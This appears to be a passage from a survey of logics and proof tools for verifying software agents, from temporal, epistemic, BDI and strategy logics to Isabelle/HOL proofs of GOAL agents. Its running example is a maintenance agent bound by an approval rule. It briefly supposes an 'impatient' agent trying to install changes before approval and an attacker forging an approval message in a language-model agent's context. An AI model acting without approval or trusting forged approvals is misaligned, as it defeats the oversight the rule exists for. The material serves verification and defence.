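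Michael Fisher, Michael Wooldridge and Alessio Lomuscio, who all contributed to the report of the 1996 panel, have spent much of their careers on logics for agents. They favour these logics not only for automation but also because operators for knowledge, intention and ability let a designer state requirements in the terms people already use to think about agents. R3, for example, is one short formula with an operator for knowledge, whereas in ordinary mathematics it took a quantifier over all runs and a comparison of what the agent had seen in each.

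### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas consist of propositions, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and operators for time. For the five-state model of the maintenance agent, the propositions can simply be the names of the states, so that $\mathit{waiting}$ is true in the state *waiting* and nowhere else. Let $\sigma(i)$ be state number $i$ of a run $\sigma$, counting from zero. Truth at position $i$ works as follows:

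- $\sigma, i \models p$ if the proposition $p$ is true in the state $\sigma(i)$.
- $\sigma, i \models \bigcirc\varphi$ if $\sigma, i+1 \models \varphi$.
- $\sigma, i \models \varphi\ \mathcal{U}\ \psi$ if there is a $k \geq i$ with $\sigma, k \models \psi$, and $\sigma, j \models \varphi$ for every $j$ with $i \leq j < k$.

The other two operators are abbreviations. "Eventually $\varphi$", or $\Diamond\varphi$, means $\mathit{true}\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi$, and "always $\varphi$", or $\Box\varphi$, means $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0 of every run.

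"Until" is slightly too strong for R1, because $\varphi\ \mathcal{U}\ \psi$ promises that $\psi$ will happen, and R1 does not promise that approval will come. The usual remedy is a weak until, $\varphi\ \mathcal{W}\ \psi$, which means $(\varphi\ \mathcal{U}\ \psi) \lor \Box\varphi$. The first two requirements are then

$$\mathrm{R1}:\ \Box(\mathit{idle} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{applied}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{approved})), \qquad \mathrm{R2}:\ \Box(\mathit{waiting} \rightarrow \Diamond(\mathit{applied} \lor \mathit{refused})).$$

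The condition $\mathit{idle}$ in R1 restarts the count each time the agent finishes with a request. Without it, one approval would cover every later change.

LTL cannot state R3 or R4, since neither is a property of single runs. R5 is awkward in every logic in this section because these logics have no clock and no variables for changes or times. If the company had only six possible changes, each could have its own propositions, and if every step took exactly one minute, nested "next" operators could count ten minutes. Lomuscio and Penczek also describe extensions to real time.

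### Computation tree logic

Computation tree logic (CTL) is the standard logic of branching time. Its formulas are true or false at a state, and each temporal operator comes with a quantifier over the paths that start there, either $A$ ("on all paths") or $E$ ("on some path").

- $s \models AX\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every successor of $s$.
- $s \models AG\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every state on every path from $s$.
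- $s \models A(\varphi\ \mathcal{U}\ \psi)$ if every path from $s$ reaches a state where $\psi$ is true, and $\varphi$ is true at every earlier state on the path.

$EX\varphi$ says that $\varphi$ holds in the next state on at least one path, and $EG\varphi$ says that $\varphi$ holds in every state on at least one path. $E(\varphi\ \mathcal{U}\ \psi)$ says that on at least one path $\psi$ eventually holds and $\varphi$ holds until then. $AF\varphi$ says that $\varphi$ eventually holds on all paths, and $EF\varphi$ says that it eventually holds on at least one.

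The requirement that it is always possible to restart the system becomes $AG\,EF\,\mathit{idle}$. LTL cannot express this requirement, as a small example shows. Suppose a system has two states, *idle* and *waiting*, and can stay in either or move between them. It meets the requirement because it can reach *idle* from both states. If we delete the transition from *waiting* to *idle*, the system can get stuck in *waiting* and the requirement fails. But every run of the new system was also a run of the old one, so any LTL formula that holds for all the old runs still holds. Therefore no LTL formula can hold for the first system and fail for the second, as the requirement does.

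CTL has a gap of its own. R2 fails in the five-state model because the approver may never reply, and a designer may want to show that R2 holds provided the system never stays in *waiting* forever. In LTL this is

$$\Box\Diamond\neg\mathit{waiting} \rightarrow \Box(\mathit{waiting} \rightarrow \Diamond(\mathit{applied} \lor \mathit{refused})).$$

The assumption and the conclusion have to concern the same path. CTL attaches a separate path quantifier to each operator, so it can't express this. CTL* drops that restriction and contains both LTL and CTL.

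### Checking R1 by hand

In CTL, R1 says that no path from *idle* gets to *applied* without first passing through *approved*:

$$AG\,(\mathit{idle} \rightarrow \neg E(\neg\mathit{approved}\ \mathcal{U}\ \mathit{applied})).$$

A model checker evaluates the formula from the inside out, so on the five-state model it first finds the set $X$ of states where $E(\neg\mathit{approved}\ \mathcal{U}\ \mathit{applied})$ is true.

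The search starts with $X = \{\mathit{applied}\}$ and repeatedly adds any state that has a successor in $X$ and in which $\mathit{approved}$ is false, until nothing changes. The only state that leads to *applied* is *approved*, where the proposition $\mathit{approved}$ is true, so the search stops without adding anything. *Idle* is not in $X$, so R1 holds.

Now suppose that a programmer makes the agent go ahead after a time-out, which adds a transition from *waiting* to *applied*. The search runs differently:

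1. $X = \{\mathit{applied}\}$.
2. *Waiting* now leads to *applied*, so $X = \{\mathit{applied}, \mathit{waiting}\}$.
3. *Idle* leads to *waiting*, so $X = \{\mathit{applied}, \mathit{waiting}, \mathit{idle}\}$.
4. *Refused* leads to *idle*, so it joins as well. *Approved* never does.

*Idle* is in $X$, so R1 fails. Following the additions backwards from *idle* gives the counterexample *idle*, *waiting*, *applied*, which shows the programmer exactly how the fault occurs. Nobody had to think of an invariant in either case.

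Unlike the hand proof of R1, this check covers only one request at a time. Its result extends to concurrent requests only because the rules for one change never depend on another change, and someone has to establish that independence outside the model checker.

### Epistemic logic on interpreted systems

Epistemic logic adds an operator $K_i$, where $K_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$. The standard model for computer systems is the interpreted system, which several research groups developed independently in the 1980s. Each agent has a local state, which contains whatever it can observe or has stored, and the environment has one too. A global state combines all the local states at one moment. Each agent also has a protocol, a rule that determines which actions it may take based only on the agent's local state. The actions of all the agents together determine the next global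 state.

Two global states $g$ and $g'$ look the same to agent $i$, written $g \sim_i g'$, if the agent's local state is the same in both. The truth condition is

$$g \models K_i\varphi \quad \text{if} \quad g' \models \varphi \text{ for every reachable } g' \text{ with } g \sim_i g'.$$

Only reachable states count in determining what an agent knows, so an agent can know something because the system rules out the alternative. In *What Can Machines Know*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) call this notion of knowledge external and information-based. It obeys the axioms of the modal logic S5, under which whatever an agent knows is true and an agent always knows whether it knows something.

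For R3, ignore refusals and write each global state as a pair of the agent's local state and the approver's decision. There are five: (idle, none), (waiting, none), (waiting, yes), (told, yes) and (applied, yes). Normally the system goes through them in this order and returns to the start. Let $\mathit{ok}$ be true if the decision is yes. In (waiting, yes) the agent does not know $\mathit{ok}$, because (waiting, none) looks the same to it. In (told, yes) it does know, since no reachable state combines "told" with "none". R3 is

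$$\mathrm{R3}:\ AG\,(\neg K_{\mathit{agent}}\,\mathit{ok} \rightarrow AX\,\neg\mathit{applied}).$$

In words, if the agent does not know that the change has approval, it does not apply the change in the next step. The normal system satisfies this.

An impatient agent calls the installation tool while still waiting. A gate in front of the tool rejects the call unless the approver has said yes. In (waiting, none) the call has no effect, but in (waiting, yes) it succeeds, and the system moves to (applied, yes). R1 still holds, but R3 fails. This failure matters to the company because R1 now depends entirely on the gate. The agent's protocol takes only "waiting" as input, so it permits the same call whether or not there is an approval.

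A simpler formula, $AG(\mathit{applied} \rightarrow K_{\mathit{agent}}\,\mathit{ok})$, resembles R3, but the impatient agent would satisfy it. After a successful installation, the agent knows that there was an approval, because the gate would otherwise have rejected the call.

LTL and CTL cannot express R3 because the truth of their formulas depends only on the graph of states and transitions. If the approver's decision appeared on the agent's screen immediately, the impatient agent's graph could stay the same, but the agent would know $\mathit{ok}$ in (waiting, yes) and R3 would hold.

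Operators for knowledge can also require ignorance, which is useful for privacy. Lomuscio and Penczek give the example of the dining cryptographers, a protocol due to David Chaum. Three cryptographers learn that somebody has already paid for their dinner, either one of them or the US National Security Agency. They want to find out whether it was the agency without exposing a colleague who paid. Each flips a coin that only he and one neighbour can see, so everyone sees two coins. Each then announces whether his two coins match, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. Every coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel out, and the number of announced differences is odd exactly if a cryptographer paid. For the first cryptographer, the requirement is

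$$AG\big(\mathit{odd} \land \neg\mathit{paid}_1 \rightarrow AX(K_1(\mathit{paid}_2 \lor \mathit{paid}_3) \land \neg K_1\mathit{paid}_2 \land \neg K_1\mathit{paid}_3)\big).$$

He learns that one of the other two paid, but not which one. A log of one dinner cannot establish that he doesn't know which one, because that depends on what else could have happened.

CTL with knowledge can state R1, R2 and R3. It cannot state R4, because it does not record who controls which transition.

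### BDI logic

Knowledge does not explain why an agent acts, so BDI logics add operators for desires and intentions, following the philosopher Michael Bratman. In his theory, an intention is more than a strong desire because the agent is committed to it and does not keep reconsidering it. An agent that intends to install an update tonight plans around the update and ignores options that conflict with it.

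Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this into a logic. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, present, a model is a set of possible worlds with three kinds of relation between them. One kind says which world follows when an agent acts, and each world has at most one successor. The second gives the set $B_i(w)$ of worlds compatible with what agent $i$ believes at world $w$. The third gives the set $P_i(w)$ of worlds compatible with what the agent prefers. The truth conditions have the same form as for knowledge:

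- $w \models \mathit{Bel}_i\,\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every world in $B_i(w)$.
- $w \models \mathit{Pref}_i\,\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every world in $P_i(w)$.

Unlike knowledge, belief can be false, because $w$ need not be in $B_i(w)$. The model also requires $P_i(w) \subseteq B_i(w)$, so an agent prefers only what it considers possible, but it "prefers" everything it believes. For example, an agent that believes a disk has failed counts as preferring that the disk has failed, although it may prefer that the disk work later.

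Cohen and Levesque then define intention in three stages. Here $F$ means "eventually", $G$ means "from now on", and $\mathit{Happ}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$ means that agent $i$ is about to do $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ is true afterwards.

$$\mathit{AGoal}_i\,\varphi = \mathit{Pref}_i\,F\varphi \land \mathit{Bel}_i\,\neg\varphi$$

$$\mathit{PGoal}_i\,\varphi = \mathit{AGoal}_i\,\varphi \land \big(\mathit{AGoal}_i\,\varphi\ \mathcal{U}\ (\mathit{Bel}_i\,\varphi \lor \mathit{Bel}_i\,G\neg\varphi)\big)$$

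$$\mathit{Intend}_i\,\varphi = \mathit{PGoal}_i\,\varphi \land \mathit{Bel}_i\,F\,\exists\alpha\,\mathit{Happ}_{i:\alpha}\,\varphi$$

An agent has the achievement goal "the server has the update" if it wants this to be true at some point and believes that it is not true yet. The goal is persistent if the agent keeps it until it believes that the server has the update or never will. A persistent goal is an intention if the agent also believes that one of its own actions will eventually put the update in place.

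Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention in terms of other attitudes avoids some unwanted conclusions. For example, an agent can intend to install an update and believe that the installation will interrupt the service without intending the interruption. But Meyer and colleagues find the approach surprising, since Bratman had argued that intention cannot be reduced to other attitudes.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead treated belief, desire and intention as separate primitives in a logic of branching time. The overview *Rao and Georgeff* notes that neither philosophers nor AI researchers have agreed on which combination of attitudes best characterises a rational agent. In the version in *Formal Methods in DAI*, which Rao and Georgeff wrote with Munindar Singh, each agent has selected a set of paths at each moment, and it intends $p$ if $p$ eventually occurs on all of them. The three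 criticise Cohen and Levesque's theory for implying that persistence is enough for success, since an agent may persist without knowing how to succeed.

A BDI formula can state a requirement that comes before any action:

$$AG\,(\mathit{Int}_{\mathit{agent}}\,\mathit{applied} \rightarrow \mathit{Bel}_{\mathit{agent}}\,\mathit{ok}).$$

The agent should not even intend to apply a change unless it believes that the change has approval. This requirement is weaker than R3 in one respect, because an agent deceived by a forged approval still satisfies it. Singh and his co-authors note that researchers customarily define knowledge as true belief, and adding the condition that $\mathit{ok}$ is true brings the formula closer to R3. R1 and R2 need only the temporal part of the logic. BDI logic does not help with R4. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) describes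 traditional BDI logics as generally too weak to represent ability.

### Alternating-time temporal logic and strategy logic

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) states what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. Its models are games in which all agents choose a move at the same time, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A strategy for an agent is a function that takes the sequence of states so far and returns a move. For a group $A$, the formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\varphi$ is true at a state if there is a strategy for each member such that $\varphi$ holds on every path that can result when the members follow them. R4 becomes

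$$\mathrm{R4}:\ \langle\langle\emptyset\rangle\rangle\Box\,(\mathit{waiting} \rightarrow \langle\langle \mathit{agent}, \mathit{approver} \rangle\rangle\Diamond\,\mathit{applied}).$$

The empty group has no moves to choose, so $\langle\langle\emptyset\rangle\rangle\Box$ means "at every state on every path", like $AG$ in CTL.

When the five-state model includes an outsider, the approver chooses a decision in *waiting*, and the outsider either lets the message through or blocks it. A blocked message leaves the system in *waiting*. In *approved*, the agent can apply the change without interference. The computation of the states from which the agent and the approver can force $\mathit{applied}$ starts with *applied* and repeatedly adds each state from which they have a joint move that leads into the set whatever the outsider does. This adds *approved* but not *waiting*, where the outsider can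 always block the message, so R4 fails.

If the outsider had no power to block and a slow approver caused all the waiting, the graph of states and transitions would be the same, but R4 would hold. CTL therefore cannot express R4. The CTL formula $EF\,\mathit{applied}$ is true at *waiting* in both cases, because it requires only that $\mathit{applied}$ be reachable if everyone cooperates.

ATL has no operator for knowledge, so it cannot state R3. It also has no names for strategies. Suppose that the agent is able to apply a change directly from *waiting*, and that nobody can block messages. The formula

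$$\langle\langle \mathit{agent} \rangle\rangle(\neg\mathit{applied}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{approved}) \land \langle\langle \mathit{agent}, \mathit{approver} \rangle\rangle\Diamond\,\mathit{applied}$$

seems to say that the agent can be both safe and useful. But each half may rely on a different strategy. The agent could meet the first half by refusing everything, and the second by applying every change immediately.

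Strategy logic solves this by quantifying over strategies and giving them names. An assignment gives a strategy to each variable and each agent. $\exists x\,\varphi$ is true if some choice of strategy for $x$ makes $\varphi$ true, and $\forall x\,\varphi$ if every choice does. $(a, x)\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true once agent $a$ follows the strategy assigned to $x$. When every agent has a strategy, only one run can result, and the operators for time have their LTL meaning on that run. Let $b(x,y,z)$ stand for $(\mathit{agent},x)(\mathit{approver},y)(\mathit{outsider},z)$. The combined requirement is

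$$\exists x\,\big(\forall y\,\forall z\ b(x,y,z)\,(\neg\mathit{applied}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{approved})\ \land\ \exists y\,\forall z\ b(x,y,z)\,\Diamond\,\mathit{applied}\big).$$

The same strategy $x$ now has to keep unapproved changes out whatever the approver does, and get a change through when the approver helps. R4 alone, at *waiting*, is $\exists x\,\exists y\,\forall z\ b(x,y,z)\,\Diamond\,\mathit{applied}$. Strategy logic has no operator for knowledge, so it still cannot express R3.

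In this form, both logics let strategies depend on parts of the state that the agent cannot see. *Formal Methods in DAI* uses the example of a safe. An agent that can dial every combination has a strategy that opens the safe, since one of them is right, but if the agent does not know which one, it does not know how to open the safe. A more realistic semantics for ability requires an agent to make the same choice in situations that look the same to it. This is called imperfect information, and it makes model checking much harder.

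### What model checking costs

For each logic, the table lists the running requirements that the logic cannot state (R5 is omitted) and how hard model checking and satisfiability checking are. The model-checking entries assume a finite model with every state written out. A formula is satisfiable, or consistent, if some model makes it true.

| Logic | Cannot state | Model checking | Satisfiability |
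|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | R3, R4 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | R3, R4 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL with knowledge | R4 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| BDI logic over CTL | R4 | polynomial time | decidable |
| ATL, agents see the whole state | R3 | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic, agents see the whole state | R3 | nonelementary | undecidable |

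In the worst case, the time needed to solve an EXPTIME-complete problem grows exponentially with the length of the input. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) contains the model-checking results for LTL and CTL, and Wolper's 1983 paper contains the satisfiability result for LTL. The other entries are established results for these logics.

The right-hand columns support Halpern and Vardi's argument. For CTL, with or without knowledge, and for ATL, checking a formula in a given model is far easier than finding out whether the formula has a model. The table also shows that expressive power adds to the computation required, since strategy logic, the most expressive of these logics about ability, requires by far the most.

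Imperfect information changes the entry for ATL. If agents see only part of the state and choose each move from what they currently see, model checking is decidable but NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial algorithm. If they also remember everything they have seen (perfect recall), it is undecidable, as Huang and van der Meyden point out, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every finite model and every ATL formula. A particular case may still be easy, but R4 has the features that cause the difficulty, because the agent and the approver work as a team and see different things.

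Huang and van der Meyden let knowledge depend on current observations instead of perfect recall. They treat each agent's strategy as part of the global state, so a formula can express what an agent knows given the strategy it is following. Model checking for their full logic is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed may grow exponentially. For some useful fragments, the complexity falls to PSPACE, no worse than for LTL.

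"Polynomial time" can also be misleading, because the model can be very large. For CTL, the time grows in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. For LTL, it grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the model. Formulas are usually short, so the size of the model matters more. Engineers write a short program with variables instead of listing the states, and as Lomuscio and Penczek note, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables (the state explosion problem).

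The system from the hand proof of R1 shows how quickly the number of states grows. For each change, a state records whether the change has been requested, approved, delivered to the inbox, applied or refused. Eight combinations are reachable: one where the change is unrequested, six where it is open or refused and its approval is missing, given or delivered, and one where the agent has applied it. With $n$ possible changes there are $8^n$ reachable states, just over a billion for ten changes and about $10^{27}$ for thirty, while the description of the five kinds of step stays the same length. An algorithm that is linear in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of changes.

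If one measures complexity by the length of the program instead, CTL model checking becomes PSPACE-complete and loses its advantage over LTL. ATL model checking becomes EXPTIME-complete, even when every agent can observe the whole state.

Model checkers perform better than these figures suggest because they rarely store states one by one. An ordered binary decision diagram, which is a compact representation of a Boolean formula, can describe a huge set of states at once if the set is regular enough. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) reports that such techniques can verify the dining cryptographers protocol with eight or more participants, in models of about $10^{36}$ states. That protocol is highly regular because every participant follows the same few rules, and the same tools may fail on a less regular system of the same size.

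### What mental operators refer to

The most serious objection to these logics is that their formulas have no definite meaning for a given program. A BDI model represents the agent's preferences as a relation between possible worlds, but nothing in the code of a maintenance agent determines which worlds belong to $P_i(w)$. Two modellers could follow the rules of the logic, choose different relations for the same program, and reach opposite conclusions about what the agent intends. The company therefore learns little about the program from a proof about such a model. The 1996 panel made the same complaint about Shoham's proposal. In 2012, Yadav and Sardina still saw a sizable gap between agent programs and their verification, because BDI logics do not represent the plans that a program contains.

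Interpreted systems handle knowledge well because the relation $\sim_i$ follows from the agent's local state, the list of variables the agent can read, so the modeller does not have to add it. The program and its environment therefore determine whether the agent knows that a change has approval. If a restart wipes the inbox, the agent no longer knows about the approvals that were in it.

The definition also gives a clear answer for a language-model agent, whose local state is the text in the model's context and any notes it has stored. If an attacker can insert a message that looks exactly like a real approval, the same text can occur with and without an approval. The agent therefore does not know that the change has been approved, however confident its output sounds. To satisfy R3, the company has to make approvals impossible to forge.

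This kind of knowledge differs from the ordinary kind because an agent that knows some facts automatically knows everything that follows from them, a problem known as logical omniscience. For example, if the approver encrypts every decision with a fixed key that the agent does not have, each encrypted message corresponds to exactly one decision. An agent holding an encrypted "yes" therefore counts as knowing that the change has approval, although it has no practical way to read the message. The operator describes the information an agent has, whether or not the agent can use it.

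The answer does not carry over to desires and intentions either, because a local state does not by itself determine what an agent wants. Many BDI agents have a library of plans, each describing how to reach a goal when some condition holds. Yadav and Sardina use these plans to connect desires and intentions to the program. Their version of ATL allows an agent only the strategies that its plans and goals would produce. It can therefore be used to check whether a group that could in principle achieve something also has the plans and goals to do so. In their example, two players compete to bring a piece of gold to a depot. A player with plans for moving, picking up and depositing gold can win, but if it lacks plans for picking up gold, its opponent may win instead.

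For the maintenance agent, the corresponding test is whether its plans are enough to get an approved change through. An agent whose only plan is to refuse fails this test, although under ordinary ATL it might still count as having the ability, because it could have chosen other moves. Yadav and Sardina consider only single-action plans. Leask's *GROVE* defines how agents should revise their intentions, using constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of their plans. Both proposals base intentions on the program, but only for an agent with explicit plans that a verifier can inspect.

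## The case for machine-checked proof in higher-order logic

Dedicated logics give up expressive power so that a program can find the answer by itself. Supporters of higher-order logic (HOL) reply that a program can also check an answer that somebody else has found, which does not require a weak language. They think an engineer should write the requirement in a logic rich enough for most ordinary mathematics and have a proof assistant check every step of the proof.

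HOL gives every expression a type. The basic types include truth values and individuals, such as changes. For any two types $\alpha$ and $\beta$ there is also a type $\alpha \Rightarrow \beta$ of functions from one to the other, and quantifiers can range over any type. A set of changes is a function from changes to truth values, and a run is a function from moments to states. The claim from the hand proof of R1 carries over almost unchanged:

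$$\forall \sigma.\ \mathit{Run}\ \sigma \rightarrow \forall n\ c.\ \mathit{done}\,(\sigma\,n)\ c \rightarrow \mathit{ok}\,(\sigma\,n)\ c.$$

Here $\mathit{Run}\ \sigma$ means that $\sigma$ starts with five empty sets and each later state either equals the one before or follows from it by one of the five kinds of step. HOL can also express R3, R4 and R5, because it can quantify over runs and strategies and includes ordinary arithmetic. The proof covers infinitely many possible changes, unlike a model checker's search.

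Users have to trust only the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant. Only the kernel can certify a theorem, and it must do so by applying one of a fixed list of inference rules to theorems it has already certified. The steps may come from a person, a search program or a language model, and a mistake in them leaves the theorem unproved.

*On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, 2021) describes two main branches of proof assistants. HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (which researchers have also used to study agents that reason about their own proofs) are based on higher-order logic. Agda, Coq and Lean are based on dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value, so that "list of length $n$" is a type. In both branches, someone proposes a proof and a kernel checks it, so experience with Lean is relevant to how much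 work Isabelle/HOL would take.

HOL is so expressive that no algorithm can settle every question stated in it. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, notes that Gödel's work rules out a proof system for HOL that is both sound and complete if function types contain all functions. Complete systems exist for Leon Henkin's more permissive semantics, which also admits models with fewer functions. Even then, a proof search may run forever if no proof exists.

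Isabelle/HOL includes Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs with the help of automatic provers, and Nitpick, which looks for counterexamples. These tools are useful for routine cases, such as showing that delivering an approval preserves the invariant. But somebody still has to notice that the invariant must mention the inbox, as in the hand proof.

### Deep and shallow embeddings

A user of HOL can keep the operators for time and knowledge, because the logics they come from can be embedded in HOL. There are two ways to do this. The example here is epistemic logic with the maintenance agent as the only agent, so $K$ and $\sim$ need no subscripts.

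In a deep embedding, formulas are data. The user declares a data type whose members are propositions and whatever one can build from them with "not", "implies" and $K$. A recursive definition then determines when a formula is true:

$$g \models K\varphi \quad \text{if} \quad \forall g'.\ g \sim g' \rightarrow g' \models \varphi.$$

In a shallow embedding, there is no such data type. A formula is a function from states to truth values, and $K$ is an abbreviation:

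$$K\varphi \;:=\; \lambda g.\ \forall g'.\ g \sim g' \rightarrow \varphi\ g'.$$

The notation $\lambda g$ means "the function that takes $g$ to the following". When Isabelle unfolds $K\,\mathit{ok}$ in the shallow version, the result is an ordinary statement about states, which Sledgehammer and Nitpick can work on immediately. The deep version suits theorems about the logic itself, such as Wolper's theorem that no LTL formula expresses "at every second step". His proof counts the next-operators in a formula, which the shallow version doesn't allow because it represents a formula as a function from states to truth values, with no operators to count.

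Anyone who uses both versions needs to know that they agree. Benzmüller showed how Isabelle can prove this automatically for a simple modal logic whose operator can be read as $K$. The proof uses induction on the formula. For $K\varphi$, both definitions unfold to a claim about every $g'$ with $g \sim g'$, and the induction hypothesis covers $\varphi$ at each of those states. He also compares a heavy shallow embedding, in which every formula takes the whole model as an argument, with a light one that fixes the model in advance. He conjectures that the light one is better for some reasoning tasks and gives some evidence.

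That logic is propositional, so it needs a separate proposition for each change. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) adds quantifiers over individuals, which allow formulas such as "the agent knows that every change in the queue has approval". The quantifiers made the agreement proof considerably harder, because the light embedding has only countably many variables, which cannot refer to every member of an uncountable domain. Benzmüller and Kirchner therefore first proved in Isabelle that every model contains a countable model in which the same formulas are true. They assume that the same individuals exist in every state, which is reasonable for a fixed list of possible changes.

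### Beliefs and goals in GOAL

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues designed GOAL, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals, to connect agent programs to agent logics. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, they argued that nobody could use the logics to verify programs in existing agent languages, because the logics treated a goal as a state to reach and the languages treated it as a plan to carry out. The paper included a proof theory for GOAL, and in 2007 they published a full verification framework.

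A GOAL agent has two databases of propositional formulas, a belief base $\Sigma$ and a goal base $\Gamma$. In the version that Alexander Birch Jensen of the Technical University of Denmark later formalised, the two mental operators have these meanings:

- $B\varphi$ is true if $\Sigma$ entails $\varphi$.
- $G\varphi$ is true if $\Sigma$ does not entail $\varphi$ but some formula in $\Gamma$ does.

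Suppose the agent's only goal is "the server has the update and is running", and it believes the server is running. It then has the goal that the server has the update, but not the goal that the server is running, because it believes that is already true. An agent may also have two incompatible goals at once, since $G\varphi$ and $G\psi$ together do not imply $G(\varphi \land \psi)$.

Two people who inspect the same GOAL agent at the same moment must agree on what it believes and wants, because both can read its databases. This answers the complaint that mental operators have no definite meaning for a given program.

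### From single actions to whole runs

A GOAL program consists of conditional actions, each with a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals. A very simple maintenance agent could have two:

- *Ask*, if $G\,\mathit{applied} \land \neg B\,\mathit{ok}$. Afterwards $B\,\mathit{ok}$ is true.
- *Apply*, if $G\,\mathit{applied} \land B\,\mathit{ok}$. Afterwards $B\,\mathit{applied}$ is true.

Proofs about single actions use Hoare triples. The triple $\{\varphi\}\ b\ \{\psi\}$ means that if $\varphi$ is true when action $b$ gets its turn, $\psi$ is true afterwards. If $b$'s own condition is false, $b$ does nothing, so $\psi$ must hold in the unchanged state.

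Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), proved in Isabelle/HOL that such triples are enough to establish certain temporal properties of the whole agent. Let $\Pi$ be the set of the agent's conditional actions. The first result concerns safety:

$$\varphi\ \mathrm{unless}\ \psi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \{\varphi \land \neg\psi\}\ b\ \{\varphi \lor \psi\}\ \text{for every } b \in \Pi.$$

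"$\varphi$ unless $\psi$" means that once $\varphi$ is true, it stays true until $\psi$ becomes true, which may never happen. For R1, we take "$\neg B\,\mathit{applied}$ unless $B\,\mathit{ok}$" and check both actions in a state where the agent believes neither *applied* nor *ok*. *Ask* makes $B\,\mathit{ok}$ true. *Apply* does nothing, because its condition requires $B\,\mathit{ok}$. So the property holds on every run, and we can prove this without examining any runs.

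For liveness, one action also has to make progress. "$\varphi$ ensures $\psi$" means that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true, and that $\psi$ does become true. To prove it, one needs the triples above and at least one action $b$ with

$$\{\varphi \land \neg\psi\}\ b\ \{\psi\}.$$

This holds because the framework considers only fair runs, in which every action occurs infinitely often. If $\psi$ never came true, $\varphi$ would stay true forever by the first condition. But then $b$ would eventually occur and make $\psi$ true, a contradiction.

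"Ensures" steps can form a chain. For the maintenance agent, $G\,\mathit{applied} \land \neg B\,\mathit{ok}$ ensures $G\,\mathit{applied} \land B\,\mathit{ok}$, with *ask* as the helpful action. This first step also needs a frame axiom, a statement of what an action leaves unchanged. Here the axiom is that asking does not make the agent believe it has applied the change. The second state then ensures $B\,\mathit{applied}$, with *apply* as the helpful action. The framework's notation for the combined result is $\varphi \mapsto \psi$, read "$\varphi$ leads to $\psi$". Jensen proved that $\varphi \mapsto \psi$ implies $\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\psi$ at every moment of every fair run, which is the form of R2.

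### The Blocks World proof

Jensen's main example comes from Blocks World for Teams, a simulated environment in which agents fetch coloured blocks from rooms. In the simplified version, one agent has to collect one block. It starts in a drop zone, goes to the room with the block, moves next to the block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. Only one of its five actions is possible in any state. The theorem is

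$$B\,\mathit{in\text{-}dropzone} \land \neg B\,\mathit{at\text{-}block} \land \neg B\,\mathit{holding} \land G\,\mathit{collect}\ \mapsto\ B\,\mathit{collect}.$$

The proof has five "leads to" steps, one for each action, and joins them by transitivity.

Jensen also had to prove that the description of the actions was consistent. Suppose one triple implied that the agent is holding the block after putting it down, and another implied that it is not. No agent could satisfy both, and anyone who took them as axioms could prove anything. Jensen therefore proved that for any description that passes a consistency test, there is a way of updating beliefs that satisfies all its triples. He then proved that the Blocks World description passes the test.

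The framework takes about 2,400 lines of Isabelle code, and the example another 1,100. That is a lot for an agent that passes through six mental states to reach its goal, since a model checker could search them immediately. Jensen himself wrote in an earlier paper, *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (2021), that a propositional version of the framework is in many ways similar to model checking. He thought a more expressive version might have advantages over finite models, but called this speculative.

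The general theorems are a better argument for the approach. Jensen's formalisation is a deep embedding of GOAL's logic, so Isabelle can check that the proof rules are sound for every agent the framework can describe, however many propositions it uses. When De Boer and colleagues proved that the axioms for $B$ and $G$ are sound and complete, they left the reader to check soundness. In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, Jensen argued that engineers who rely on a verification tool need better evidence for the tool itself than testing can provide.

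### From program code to the logic

In 2022 the framework still handled only single agents and propositional logic. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022), which proposes a different way to verify GOAL programs, says that the Isabelle version gives high confidence but covers only a subset of GOAL. Jensen reported that the proofs about the example agent could become quite tedious to write by hand, because Isabelle's automation does not suit them without further work.

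A more fundamental limitation is that the theorem is about a description of the agent in the logic, and a person has to help produce that description from the program. In GOAL, an agent learns what its actions achieved mainly by observing its environment. The program's specification of the action "go to a room" has a trivial precondition and effect, and separate code updates the agent's beliefs when it perceives that it is in a new room. The logic has no model of the environment, so Jensen's method attaches this code to the action and treats arrival in the room as the action's guaranteed effect. The programmer has to mark which code belongs to which action, which requires knowledge of the environment. The 2022 paper did not formalise this translation in Isabelle.

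The translation rests on four assumptions:

- Nobody but the agent acts.
- Every action has a predetermined outcome.
- The agent knows everything relevant at the start.
- Actions take no time.

In Blocks World for Teams, an agent normally finds the blocks by entering the rooms, but Jensen had to put the blocks' positions into the agent's initial beliefs.

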